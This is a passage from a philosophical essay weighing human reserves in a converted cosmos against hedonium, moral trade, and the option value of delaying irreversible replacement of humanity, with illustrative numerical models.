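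"Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares three outcomes: humans get all resources, digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources get all of them, or those digital minds get almost everything and humans keep a small share. Shulman and Bostrom find it attractive, before the outcome is known, to make the first two less likely in exchange for a better chance of the third. Their reasons include hedging against moral error, respect for a plurality of values, strategic considerations and realpolitik. They would also add measures against the efficient production of misery, even if humans lose something as a result, because misery is bad on almost every moral view. They suggest a protected human share could be permissible because societies already protect minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.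 They expect it to be easier to describe such a future than to stop one side from later overriding the other's interests.

Baum and Owe (2022) develop the idea most fully in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They imagine a genie that will grant humanity one wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow, but can't do its own moral reasoning. They propose wishing for it to preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and to "radically optimize" everything else, which means rearranging it to score as highly as possible by some moral standard. They leave open where the boundary should be, what should happen inside it, and which standard to use. Baum (2026) published a later version in the journal *Futures*.

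The main argument for reserving a share of the cosmos for humans and maximizing welfare in the rest is that neither side gives up much. The boundary could enclose the Solar System, or even the Milky Way, and still leave almost all of the accessible cosmos for maximizing welfare. People would lose little that they have now, since humans have sent only five probes toward interstellar space and have otherwise mostly just looked at the stars. But they would give up any chance of expanding beyond the boundary, and possibly some astronomy.

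The main argument against the binary is that Earth has no claim to an exemption if what matters is how good a thing could become. Someone who values ecosystems for their richness might rather turn a desert into a forest than preserve it. Baum and Owe accept the logic of this argument and reject favoring humans merely because of their species. They still find the case for the binary compelling, but admit they can't definitively refute the alternative.

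They also suggest that the binary, preserving Earth and optimizing everything else, might be the best outcome and not just a compromise. If preserving things has some finite value, and that value is greatest for a living planet, it could outweigh the gains from optimizing Earth, but not the gains from optimizing anywhere else. That value would have to be very large, because the matter of one planet could produce so much welfare, and the total view gives preservation itself no weight.

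Uncertainty is a separate reason to reserve a share for humans. We could be wrong about whether to convert the cosmos, or the conversion could fail. An AI told to maximize happiness might fill the universe with worthless smiley faces, and an intact Earth would then contain all the remaining value. The risk of such a failure gives even a convinced total utilitarian a reason to keep humans, at least until she is sure that the hedonium works, though the reserve would not help if the failure also breached its boundary. Some people may conclude that we shouldn't alter the cosmos at all while we are uncertain. Baum and Owe reply that virtually every decision involves uncertainty, and that we have to be able to make important ones anyway.

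### Whether the other galaxies matter

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, rejects Bostrom's claim that the Milky Way preserve is consistent with giving morality great weight. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant to whether it is right. By sparing the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 beings who will thrive for trillions of years over 10^45 who would be even happier for about as long. If utilitarianism is true, as the story assumes, that choice would be a far greater wrong than any other that anyone has committed on Earth.

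Reserving one galaxy for humans changes the total value by the same amount however many other galaxies there are. Let *n* be the number of other galaxies, *h* the value of a galaxy of hedonium, and *r* the value of a galaxy of humans and their descendants. Converting every galaxy to hedonium produces *nh* + *h*, and reserving one for humans produces *nh* + *r*. The difference is *h* − *r*, whatever *n* is.

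Bostrom argued that if a small share of the cosmos were reserved for humans, the good the AI could achieve would be nearly as great "in fractional terms" as it would be without the preserve. Häggström compares this argument to justifying a murder on the grounds that more than seven billion people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do if the choice were his. His only objection is that someone who chose it could not claim to be giving morality great weight.

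The table applies his figures to reserves of different sizes, assuming a hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each.

| Reserve | Share of the universe | Happier beings forgone |
|---|---|---|
| The Solar System | 10^−22 | 10^34 |
| The Milky Way | 10^−11 | 10^45 |
| Policy C's 0.01% (ten million galaxies) | 10^−4 | 10^52 |

Even the smallest of these reserves has an enormous cost on the total view.

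One reply is that fractions do matter if each moral theory has an equal say. When we normalize, we measure a loss against everything a theory stood to gain, and that depends on how many galaxies there are. Suppose there are *R* galaxies and humans keep *x* of them. Let the human side's score be 9*x*/(1 + 9*x*), an invented formula that gives 0.9 for one galaxy and approaches 1 for many. With 90% credence in the total view, averaging then selects the reserve that maximizes

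0.9 × (*R* − *x*)/*R* + 0.1 × 9*x*/(1 + 9*x*)

The maximum is at *x* = (√*R* − 1)/9. With a thousand galaxies, humans would get about three, and with a hundred billion they would get about 35,000. But if each galaxy of hedonium has a fixed value *k*, the first term becomes 0.9 × *k* × (*R* − *x*), and the best size for the reserve no longer depends on *R*, as Häggström's argument implies. The best reserve is zero if *k* is 1 or more, meaning that a galaxy of hedonium is worth at least as much as the best possible human future.

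So the reply works only for someone who has good reason to normalize, and Bostrom's programmer has no such reason because they already know that utilitarianism is true.

Equal say also depends on which choices we consider together. Suppose people have settled what to do with the other galaxies and are deciding only about the Milky Way. Leaving all of it to humans is now the total view's worst option, with a score of 0, and it loses to hedonium overall, 0.1 to 0.9. Humans could still ask for the Solar System, a tiny fraction of the galaxy. But if people later decided about the Solar System separately, humans might have to settle for Earth. Further decisions like this would shrink the reserve to the smallest that could support humanity, and one more would end humanity. Humans therefore do best if a single decision covers the whole universe, like the genie's one wish.

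Bostrom could also point out that he never claimed to put morality first. That explains why someone would choose the preserve, but Häggström is asking how much weight such a person gives to morality. Suppose a woman with a hundred billion dollars gives away all but one dollar, which is about the same fraction of her fortune as the Milky Way is of all galaxies. She has clearly made a great sacrifice for charity. But if she knew that her last dollar would save a billion people and spent it on chewing gum, we would doubt that she cared much about them. Bostrom's claim is reasonable if we measure the weight people give to morality by how much they give up in total, while Häggström is right if we measure it by how much good they would forgo to keep what is left. Humanity's survival is a far better reason than chewing gum, but total utilitarianism already counts the lives in the preserve and still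 finds the alternative better.

Finally, value may be bounded. Häggström assumes that what a galaxy adds doesn't depend on what the others contain. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses views that deny this, on which the value of an outcome is

V = *f*(total welfare)

where *f* always rises with welfare but never passes some maximum. Suppose each additional galaxy of hedonium closes half of the remaining gap to the maximum. After a hundred galaxies, the next one would add less than 10^−30 of the maximum. Converting everything would still be best, but by so little that almost any reason to keep humans could outweigh it.

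This reply has drawbacks. On a bounded view, what we ought to do today can depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, which the paper calls absurd. A person with some credence in the ordinary total view would also have to consider the 10^45 beings that view counts, unless she normalized the stakes across views.

The most serious difficulty is that badness doesn't seem to be bounded. A universe of agony that is ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10^22 accessible star systems, so if a common-sense utopia is close to the maximum, the worst possible future would be more than 10^22 times as bad as that utopia is good. The paper concludes that if the chance of such a future is more than about one in 10^22, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation. The assumption that lets humans keep the Milky Way with little loss of value could therefore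 also be a reason to prefer extinction.

### Trading with people who disagree

Häggström's programmer controls the whole universe and has nobody to bargain with. If several groups share control, some may refuse to give up the other galaxies unless humans keep the Milky Way, so the other galaxies matter to the decision about the Milky Way.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". For example, suppose Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer, while Paul eats meat but gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the same cause if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither changes their moral views, but both think the deal makes the world better. Utilitarians could likewise agree to leave the Milky Way alone if people who care about human survival let them use the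 galaxies beyond it to maximize welfare.

Trade could produce a result that looks exactly like a hedge. A person hedges because she has doubts, and she can do it alone. Trade requires at least two parties, but they can all be certain of their own views, so it could protect humans even if nobody had any moral uncertainty left.

Trade also has a natural starting point, which is what each party would do without a deal. Paul, for example, would keep eating meat. As Ord points out, moral uncertainty has no equivalent, so the delegates in a moral parliament need an invented disagreement point. Bostrom's original proposal lacks a suitable starting point for a different reason. Ord describes a man who wants to visit Paris but worries about the carbon emissions. He flies there and pays to offset twice the carbon, which is better for both him and the climate than staying at home. The Milky Way preserve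 doesn't compensate the utilitarian like this. If we would otherwise let the AI do what utilitarianism requires, it would convert the other galaxies anyway, so the utilitarian gets nothing in return for giving up ours.

Trade's drawback is that it rewards power. Under a trade, humans get a reserve only if they can offer something the other side wants, whereas a hedge gives them one because they might have a moral claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom similarly criticize theories that weigh people's claims by their bargaining power, saying that these come dangerously close to "might makes right" and give no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable.

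Trust is another problem. Each party has to believe that the other will keep the agreement and would not have done the same thing without it. People who could never have reached the distant galaxies give up nothing by promising to leave them to utilitarians. Utilitarians may also be unreliable partners, because most forms of consequentialism imply that they should break a promise about the Milky Way if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer.

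A trade is also guaranteed to improve things only by the standards of the people who make it. Ord thinks moral trade is very unlikely to do more harm than good overall, provided that people of all views take part. That is less reassuring when the beings with the most at stake don't exist yet. Baum and Owe likewise observe that a decision about the cosmos can't include everyone it affects, and that the best we could do might be to appoint proxies for those left out.

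Humans could also end up with a reserve without any agreement. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that different groups may divide up future resources, perhaps by taking territory in space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Humans would then survive wherever a group with enough territory wanted them to. The paper uses this possibility to dispute the idea that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. If groups that used resources in the best way controlled 30% of the cosmos, and the rest produced little of value, the future would contain about 30% of the value it could have had.

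By total utilitarian standards, such a division could be far worse than policy C, because utilitarians with half of the power would get about half of the universe instead of 99.99%. But there would be a lot of room for trade. Groups that mainly wanted humanity to survive and flourish would own many more galaxies than they needed, and could exchange most of them for help in protecting the rest.

Baum and Owe suggest a planned version, in which Earth stays as morally and politically divided as it is now and each faction gets a share of the remaining cosmos to optimize by its own standard. The factions would have to agree on the size of the shares but not on what is valuable.

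### Views that a reserve can't satisfy

A small reserve satisfies the human side only if that side cares little about what happens in the rest of the cosmos. On some views, what happens there matters. Cohen's conservatism might protect the rings of Saturn, and Baum and Owe consider the broader position that the whole cosmos deserves preservation. Its defenders value the natural processes that created stars, planets and life, even where no life is present. Some add that imposing earthly values on other worlds would be geocentric.

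On such a view, policy C might score about 0.01% instead of 90%, because it destroys 99.99% of what is worth preserving. Someone with equal credence in this view and the total view would then gain nothing by compromising, just as when the human side's score is proportional to its resources.

Baum and Owe doubt that the whole cosmos is worth preserving. They argue that since hardly anybody would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, it would be good to turn dead planets into Earths, or into something better. This argument supports the claim that life is better than bare rock, but it doesn't establish that uniform hedonium is. They also suggest adding reserves around other places of special moral significance, especially any inhabited planets, much as countries have national parks. These reserves could satisfy someone who cares about particular places, but not someone who thinks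 the whole cosmos should stay as it is.

People who want humanity to settle the universe would object for a different reason. Limiting humans to the Solar System would rule out nearly all of the expansion they hope for. Reserving the Milky Way would give humanity a hundred billion stars, which might or might not satisfy them.

The compromise works much less well if utilitronium is terrible rather than just worthless. Someone might think that filling the universe with mindless bliss would be a desecration. Suppose that, on this view, each galaxy of utilitronium is only a billionth as bad as the best human future is good. A hundred billion galaxies of it would then be a hundred times as bad as that future is good. Giving everything to humans scores 1, policy C scores about −99, and giving everything to utilitronium scores −100. On a scale where the worst of these is 0 and the best is 1, C scores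 about 0.009 instead of 0.9.

Averaging would still choose C over complete conversion until credence in the total view passed about 98.9%. Humans would survive, but people who held this view would have lost almost everything they cared about. A moral parliament could produce a worse result. If the total view had 90% of the delegates, the others would expect 0.1 from the imaginary lottery. They would value a reserve at only 0.009, because they care so much about the rest of the universe, and would refuse it. They would then lose the vote, and humanity would end.

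An attempt to make hedonium could also produce agony by accident, which would be much worse than a worthless universe of smiley faces. If the chance of this were one in a million, the expected result would include a hundred thousand galaxies of agony. On a view that gives strict priority to preventing suffering, no number of happy humans in the Milky Way could make up for that. Someone who holds this view may also object to the reserve itself, because Baum would conserve Earth "in roughly its current condition", which includes a great deal of human and animal suffering. They would care much more about Shulman and Bostrom's proposed measures against the efficient production of misery than about how large a share humans get.

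## The argument for keeping humanity alive until more is known

All the compromises considered so far would settle the future using what people now know about morality. If the people dividing up the universe are wrong about what is valuable, nearly all of it could go to waste, and a human reserve would save only what lies inside its boundary. The other reply to the argument for replacement is to put off anything irreversible until we know more, as the woman who inherited a house would do by renting it out for a year.

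### Option value

Option value is the extra worth of keeping a choice open when one may learn more before making it. The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by the economist Claude Henry from the same year analyze the choice between preserving and developing land when development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain.

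Suppose a government can dam a valley now or wait ten years to decide. The dam would produce 5 units of benefit during those ten years and 40 afterward. There is a 30% chance that a plant in the valley contains a medicine worth 100 units, and surveyors will find out within the ten years whether it does. Flooding the valley would destroy the plant permanently.

Building now yields 45. If the government waited but ignored the survey, it would build the dam, because the dam's 40 exceeds the valley's average of 30. It would then have 5 less than if it had built now. If it used the survey, it could keep the valley when the medicine exists and build the dam when it doesn't, which would yield 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 on average. The option value is 58 − 40 = 18, well above the 5 units lost by waiting.

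More generally, let *V* be what the valley turns out to be worth and *D* what the dam turns out to be worth, and let E stand for the average over everything that might be true. Then

option value = E[max(*V*, *D*)] − max(E[*V*], E[*D*])

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses a two-period model like this one to show that the difference is never negative. Intuitively, someone who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. The difference is zero if nobody learns anything, or if nothing they could learn would change the decision. If the medicine were worth at most 35, for example, the government would build the dam whatever the survey found. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, left this value out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

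The OECD describes the three conditions as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It calls the idea "quasi-option value", which distinguishes it from an older concept of option value that depends on a dislike of risk. The government in the example doesn't dislike risk and only wants the highest average benefit. So a total utilitarian could have a reason to wait even without a cautious temperament or a special attachment to humans.

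### From a valley to the universe

Bostrom (2013) applies the idea to humanity in the "Keeping our options alive" section of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He argues that we may be confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able even to imagine the best outcomes. If so, preserving our ability to recognize value and to steer the future toward it has great option value. Bostrom concludes that we must prevent existential catastrophes, which would end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently destroy most of its potential.

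Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state with four features:

- **Better judgment.** Far greater intelligence and knowledge would help us predict what each option leads to and understand what it would mean for the things we value.
- **Better coordination.** People who can solve global problems together have more options.
- **More technology and resources.** These also add options.
- **Uncorrupted values.** Our values should not get worse along the way, and ideally they would improve, so that we still want to do what is good once we can.

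The order in which humanity makes progress matters. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be an easy way to cause enormous destruction that nobody can defend against. A civilization that draws it before learning to coordinate may not survive. But stopping where we are isn't safe either. Bostrom likens humanity to a rocket in midair, which will crash if it hovers until its fuel runs out. Waiting therefore means that humanity would go on developing and put off only the final decision about what to do with the universe.

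Bostrom also imagines a genie that grants humanity one wish, but draws a more cautious lesson than Baum and Owe. Even if the genie were perfectly reliable and everyone agreed on a wish, we might choose a terrible future that looked best at the time. His examples include a rich and capable civilization of machines that aren't conscious, and a vast number of very happy minds whose lives lack some other crucial ingredient. A universe of hedonium would fit the second example if pleasure is not all that matters.

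MacAskill made a similar argument in 2014, addressed to people who think extinction would be good. Suppose we are 80% sure that each additional person makes the world worse by one unit, and 20% sure that each makes it better by one unit. If humanity lasts another two million years with ten billion lives per century, there will be 2 × 10^14 future people, and ending humanity now has an expected benefit of 1.2 × 10^14 units. But suppose that 300 years of research would settle the question. The expected harm from the 3 × 10^10 people who live in the meantime is 2.4 × 10^10 units. Waiting also gives us a 20% chance of discovering that future people make the world better, which has an expected benefit of 4 × 10^13 units, more than 1,600 times the harm.

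MacAskill concedes that research is unlikely to produce certainty. The argument doesn't need certainty, because 300 years' worth of people is only about 0.015% of the total, while the chance that we change our minds in that time may well be above 1%. In a later interview, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill says that keeping our options open is an additional argument for avoiding extinction over the next few centuries.

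In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting stuck in a bad set of futures, which includes both extinction and a world where civilization survives in a terrible form it can't escape. Ord thinks humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that humanity lacks the foresight to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. On this account, a civilization that filled the universe with the wrong thing would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if everything had gone to plan.

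The argument for waiting has five premises.

1. We are unsure what is valuable.
2. We can learn more about it.
3. Replacement is irreversible, and waiting is not.
4. Waiting is cheap.
5. Later decision-makers will act on what they learn.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a philosophy thesis, mainly criticizes the claim that our descendants would choose well, because they might be powerful without being wise or altruistic. The argument's claims about doubt, irreversibility and cost raise separate problems.

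### How much doubt the argument needs

Bostrom's argument starts from the possibility that we are "profoundly uncertain" about our ultimate aims. Even a total utilitarian who is certain that she should maximize total welfare can be unsure what welfare is. It might be pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship.

This argument differs from hedging, which requires some credence in a theory on which losing humans is bad in itself. A utilitarian who is unsure about welfare may have no such credence, because on each of her theories humans matter only for the welfare they produce. She still has a reason to wait, since using the whole universe to produce the wrong thing would be a disaster by her own standards.

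How great the disaster would be depends on how much the theories disagree. MacAskill contrasts a hedonist's ideal future, in which people might spend most of their lives on drugs that induce bliss, with one in which they discover the fundamental truths about reality and create great art. People who favor either future could think the other was worth very little. However, most lists of objective goods include pleasure, so hedonium would probably have some value even if hedonism is false. The more value it has on the other theories, the less we gain by waiting.

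Bostrom also offers a simpler argument from moral uncertainty that doesn't depend on learning more. We have a reason to prevent an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects, because biodiversity might be valuable in itself and we are sure that losing it wouldn't be good. This reasoning works when an act might be bad and can't be good. It doesn't apply to replacement, which would be enormously good if total utilitarianism and hedonism are true. The case for waiting therefore has to rely on what we might learn.

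Someone who thinks there are no objective moral truths may doubt that there is anything to learn. MacAskill answers that a person can be wrong about what she would want after full reflection, and that studying ethics could help her find out. Learning might even be easier on this view, because the question is about her own values. But then different people could learn different things, and waiting might not bring them closer to agreement about what to do with the universe.

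### What people could undo

If humanity went extinct, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which could remain habitable for several hundred million years or more. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, especially if the great apes died out too, and points out that the new species might lack the qualities we have reason to value. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* adds that extinction would still be irreversible in the sense that matters, because nobody could look at new evidence and decide to bring humanity back.

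Replacement could be even more final than an ordinary extinction, because it would use up the matter from which another species might have evolved. A successor civilization could perhaps store human DNA and recreate our species later, although that wouldn't restore the people who had died. It would also have to be able to change its mind, which the most resource-efficient hedonium could not do because it has no memory, perception or language.

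Waiting is easier to reverse than replacing humanity, because people who wait can still choose replacement later. But waiting forever would give up that option. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and suggests that never being able to transform human biology might be one too.

The argument is therefore a reason to oppose some of the strongest protections humans could have. Suppose people created an enforcement system that permanently prevented humanity from being replaced, and nobody could switch it off. If people later learned that replacement was right, they could not act on it, and nearly all of the universe's potential value would be lost. Someone who wants to preserve humanity for its own sake might welcome such a system, but someone who only wants to keep the option open should oppose it.

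Bostrom says that humanity would ideally gain the means to commit "collective euthanasia", for use in the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favored a quick end. Bostrom adds that having the means might help only if we had first become wise enough not to use them by mistake.

### What delay costs

By total utilitarian standards, delaying space settlement loses an enormous amount of value in absolute terms. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. If computers around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could support 10^38 digital people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose about 10^29 potential lives. If we count only biological humans,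 with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should not hurry, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we can realistically affect last for years or decades. Reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The 2013 paper calls even a delay of several million years "brief".

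Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* how much of the universe becomes unreachable while we wait, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Travelling at the speed of light, we could still reach about 20 billion galaxies, and we lose an average of three each year. The loss amounts to thousands of stars every second, but only about one part in five billion of the total per year.

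If humanity waited a million years, it would lose access to about 0.02% of the galaxies it can reach now. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the delay for the first billion years, by which time it is about a fifth. After ten billion years about four fifths would be out of reach, and after 150 billion years only 55 galaxies would still be reachable, including our own.

The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft that travel at only a few percent of the speed of light. But they depend on the standard model of cosmology, and these limits may not apply if the universe's expansion doesn't keep accelerating.

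Stars also burn fuel while we wait. If they last five billion years on average, as Bostrom assumes in one calculation, a year's delay wastes about one part in five billion of their energy, which roughly doubles the loss. But a civilization might do best to save its energy anyway, because some computations could become more efficient as the universe cools.

Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what we eventually accomplish in each galaxy by just one part in five billion. The fraction is the right measure because whatever people learn by waiting can improve their use of every galaxy they later reach, so the benefit grows with the size of the universe just as the loss does. Losing 0.02% of the galaxies to make the rest 1% more valuable is worthwhile whether there are ten thousand galaxies or ten billion. Häggström objected to the Milky Way preserve because a tiny fraction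 of an enormous total can still be an enormous loss. That objection doesn't apply to waiting, which can make the remaining galaxies more valuable in a way that sparing the Milky Way did not.

Delay can be much worse on views that count only living people. *Astronomical Waste* points out that rapid progress might be the only way for people alive now to survive long enough to benefit from settling space, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance speed against safety. A million-year delay, though trivial on the scale of the universe, is far too long for these people. This is a reason to hurry with medicine, and perhaps with space travel, but not with replacing humanity, which would kill the people whose lives a person-affecting utilitarian wants to extend.

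The larger drawback of waiting is the risk that something goes wrong in the meantime. It takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable galaxies, but a 1% chance of losing everything could arise within a decade. Bostrom's 2013 paper reports that estimates of existential risk for this century were typically 10% to 20%. It also cites the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, the risk reaches 1% in ten years, 9.5% in a century, and 26% in the 300 years that MacAskill imagined.

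A civilization that could convert galaxies might be much safer than ours. Bostrom argues that once there are many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster on a single planet can wipe everyone out, and that technologically mature people would have fewer dangerous inventions left to make. They could also settle other galaxies while they deliberated and leave most of the matter there unused, which would reduce both the danger of extinction and the number of galaxies lost.

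However, settling space before deciding what to do with it creates a new risk. Ord warns that a civilization's values could drift until something very different replaced it, and that scattered settlements would have to coordinate while they could still influence one another. A settlement that converted its galaxy early would make an irreversible choice without waiting for the others.

### A model with two dates

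The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Let *p* be one's credence in hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good. Utilitronium, here meaning hedonium, is worth 1 if hedonism is true and 0 if it is false. The best alternative use of the universe is worth 1 if hedonism is false and 0 if it is true.

People can commit to one of these uses now or wait until a second date. Waiting reveals the truth with probability *q* and otherwise teaches them nothing. It also brings a catastrophe that destroys all value with probability *r*. If *p* is at least 0.5, the best choice without further information is utilitronium, so

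acting now is worth *p*

waiting is worth (1 − *r*) × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*)

If *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.01, then at *p* = 0.6 acting now is worth 0.6, while waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.79. Someone who thinks hedonism is more likely true than false should still wait.

Waiting is better whenever

(1 − *r*) × *q* × (1 − *p*) > *r* × *p*

The left side is the probability that hedonism is false and people survive to find that out, which is when waiting saves them from wasting the universe. The right side is the probability that hedonism is true and a catastrophe strikes, which is when waiting ruins a future they would have got right. With these values of *q* and *r*, waiting wins only while *p* is below about 0.98. (By the same reasoning, someone whose credence in hedonism is below 0.02 should commit to the alternative at once.)

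The threshold of 0.98 is also the probability that people would learn the truth before a catastrophe if they waited indefinitely, with the same *q* and *r* in each period. So they should wait if that probability is higher than their credence in hedonism.

This table shows the threshold for other values.

| Chance of learning the truth (*q*) | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
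| 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | Waiting never wins |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | Waiting never wins | Waiting never wins |

Even a small doubt can justify waiting. If waiting carries a risk of one in a thousand and has an even chance of revealing the truth, a doubt of 0.3% is enough. But if waiting a century carries a risk of about 10%, as it would at the Stern Review's rate, and has only a 10% chance of revealing the truth, people should act now even if they are evenly divided between the two theories.

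The loss of galaxies hardly matters in comparison. If the wait lasts a million years, the value of waiting at *p* = 0.6 remains about 0.79. A wait of 100 million years lowers it only to about 0.78 and lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.94.

Other assumptions matter more. Suppose that if hedonism is false, hedonium is still worth half as much as the best alternative, because pleasure is one good among several. The threshold falls slightly, to 0.96. But if hedonium would be worth 99% as much, a 1% risk of catastrophe would outweigh the value of anything people could learn, and they shouldn't wait, whatever their credence in hedonism. If hedonium would instead be as bad as the alternative is good, the threshold rises to 0.99.

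The model also assumes that the stakes are equal under both theories. Suppose instead that hedonium is worth *K* times as much if hedonism is true as the best alternative is if hedonism is false. Acting now is then worth *pK*, and the right side of the inequality above becomes *r* × *p* × *K*. At *p* = 0.6, acting now is better than waiting once *K* exceeds 33. The total view prevailed at tiny credences under averaging for the same reason. A utilitarian who thinks there is millions of times more to gain if hedonism is true would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe to find out whether it is. The argument from option value therefore still requires comparing stakes across theories. Someone who normalizes the theories can keep *K* at 1, but the objections to normalization still apply.

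In practice, an argument or experience also usually changes someone's credence by a modest amount rather than revealing the truth all at once. Suppose a utilitarian has a credence of 0.9 in hedonism and expects that further research will either raise it to 0.95 or lower it to 0.7. She would choose hedonium in both cases, so the research has no option value for her, and even a tiny risk is reason enough not to wait for it. Only evidence that could bring her credence below one half would be useful to her.

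The alternative in the model need not be a human future. If knowledge, friendship and virtue matter as well as pleasure, digital minds might achieve more of those too. People could wait, discover that hedonism is false, and then replace humanity with digital minds for the sake of these other goods. Waiting keeps humanity alive while the question is open, but it gives no reason to expect that the answer will favor humans.

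Waiting can also stop being worthwhile while people are still unsure. Suppose a very safe civilization faces a risk of only 0.001 per century, and its credence in hedonism is 0.95. At first, each century of research has an even chance of settling whether hedonism is true, so the civilization should clearly wait. That chance falls as philosophers work through the remaining arguments. Once it drops below about 2% per century, the civilization does better to convert the universe at once, although it still thinks there is a 5% chance that this is a mistake.

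## Whether the option would be used, and whether it needs humans

The two-date model assumed that people who learned the truth about welfare would act on it. But the people who inherit the decision might follow the evidence only with probability *w*, and otherwise use the universe for selfish projects that are worth nothing on either theory. With the earlier figures (a credence of 0.6 in hedonism, an even chance of learning the truth and a 1% risk of catastrophe), waiting is then worth 0.79 × *w*. Acting now is worth 0.6, so waiting is better only if *w* is above about 0.76.

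If the others failed only by being stubborn, making hedonium whatever the evidence showed, waiting would be better as long as *w* was above 0.03. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether people can learn what is valuable, and even more on what they would do if they could not or would not learn it.

### Whether people can learn what matters

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, doubts that waiting will settle much. Every known theory of how to value populations of different sizes has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable, and Rozendal expects no agreement soon. This is a serious problem for a plan to wait a century, and less so for a plan to wait a million years, though extra time helps only if arguments change people's minds.

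In March 2025, Toby Tremlett hosted a written discussion on the EA Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, which contains a good example of an argument that might. Mogensen presented another case against neutrality about adding happy people. It compares four outcomes by the lifetime welfare of four possible people:

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
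|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | never exists | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | never exists |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | never exists |

B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels of welfare. C and D contain the same people and the same total welfare, so a utilitarian should rank D at least as high as C, and therefore at least as high as B. Neutrality implies that D is not better than A, because D only adds a happy person. It follows that B is not better than A, even though B avoids a miserable life and creates two good ones. Mogensen finds this absurd and rejects neutrality.

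Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who is nearly certain that creating happy beings has no value in itself, also found the example compelling. But St Jules took it as evidence against the idea that outcomes are good or bad overall. He expected to keep his intuition about happy beings and give up whatever conflicted with it. One exchange proves little about the next million years, but it illustrates how two people can agree that a set of claims is inconsistent and still disagree about which claim to drop.

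Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more hopeful. They expect future people to be more intelligent and to have more time for moral reflection. Future people might also have machines that let them feel what other beings feel, which would be a new kind of evidence about welfare. Another participant in the symposium suggested that people will change their minds about animals once hardly anyone eats them, because they will no longer have a habit to defend. People may often accept a moral argument only once they no longer have something to lose by accepting it. But people considering replacement would always have something to lose.

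### Whether they would act on what they learned

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They note that if this were likely under reasonably good conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. Forethought's summary lists several ways this convergence could fail to happen. Evolutionary pressures, rather than anyone's choices, could shape the future, false but catchy ideas could become dominant, or early decisions could leave later generations with few options. At the symposium, MacAskill was fairly sceptical that people would converge and thought we should not count on it.

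According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, it makes sense to leave a decision to later people only if they have better values than ours or understand the consequences better, and are also unselfish and coordinated enough to do what they conclude is right. A little progress on each isn't enough, because even a civilization that clearly sees it should hold back will go ahead if one group has strong economic reasons to and nobody can stop it.

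Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in the symposium, expects our descendants to use nearly all the energy in the universe and still achieve about 0.0001% of the value they could. He thinks they will mostly make copies of themselves and digital servants, since humans love human things. He admitted these numbers have no firm basis. MacAskill found them too pessimistic, partly because people with unusual values could get much of what they want through trade. John conceded that further reflection could change his view a lot.

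### Why the option may be missing where it is most needed

MacAskill argues that people who think extinction would be good should still wait. His argument assumes that humanity could choose extinction later if the future looked terrible.

The main objection is that people in a terrible future probably wouldn't stop. Rozendal sorts future versions of humanity by whether they are able to change course and whether they would be motivated to do so if the future looked bad. His reasoning gives this grid:

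| | Motivated to change course | Not motivated |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | The option exists, but the future is probably good anyway | No option, because powerful people don't care |
| **Unable** | No option, because people who care can't act | No option |

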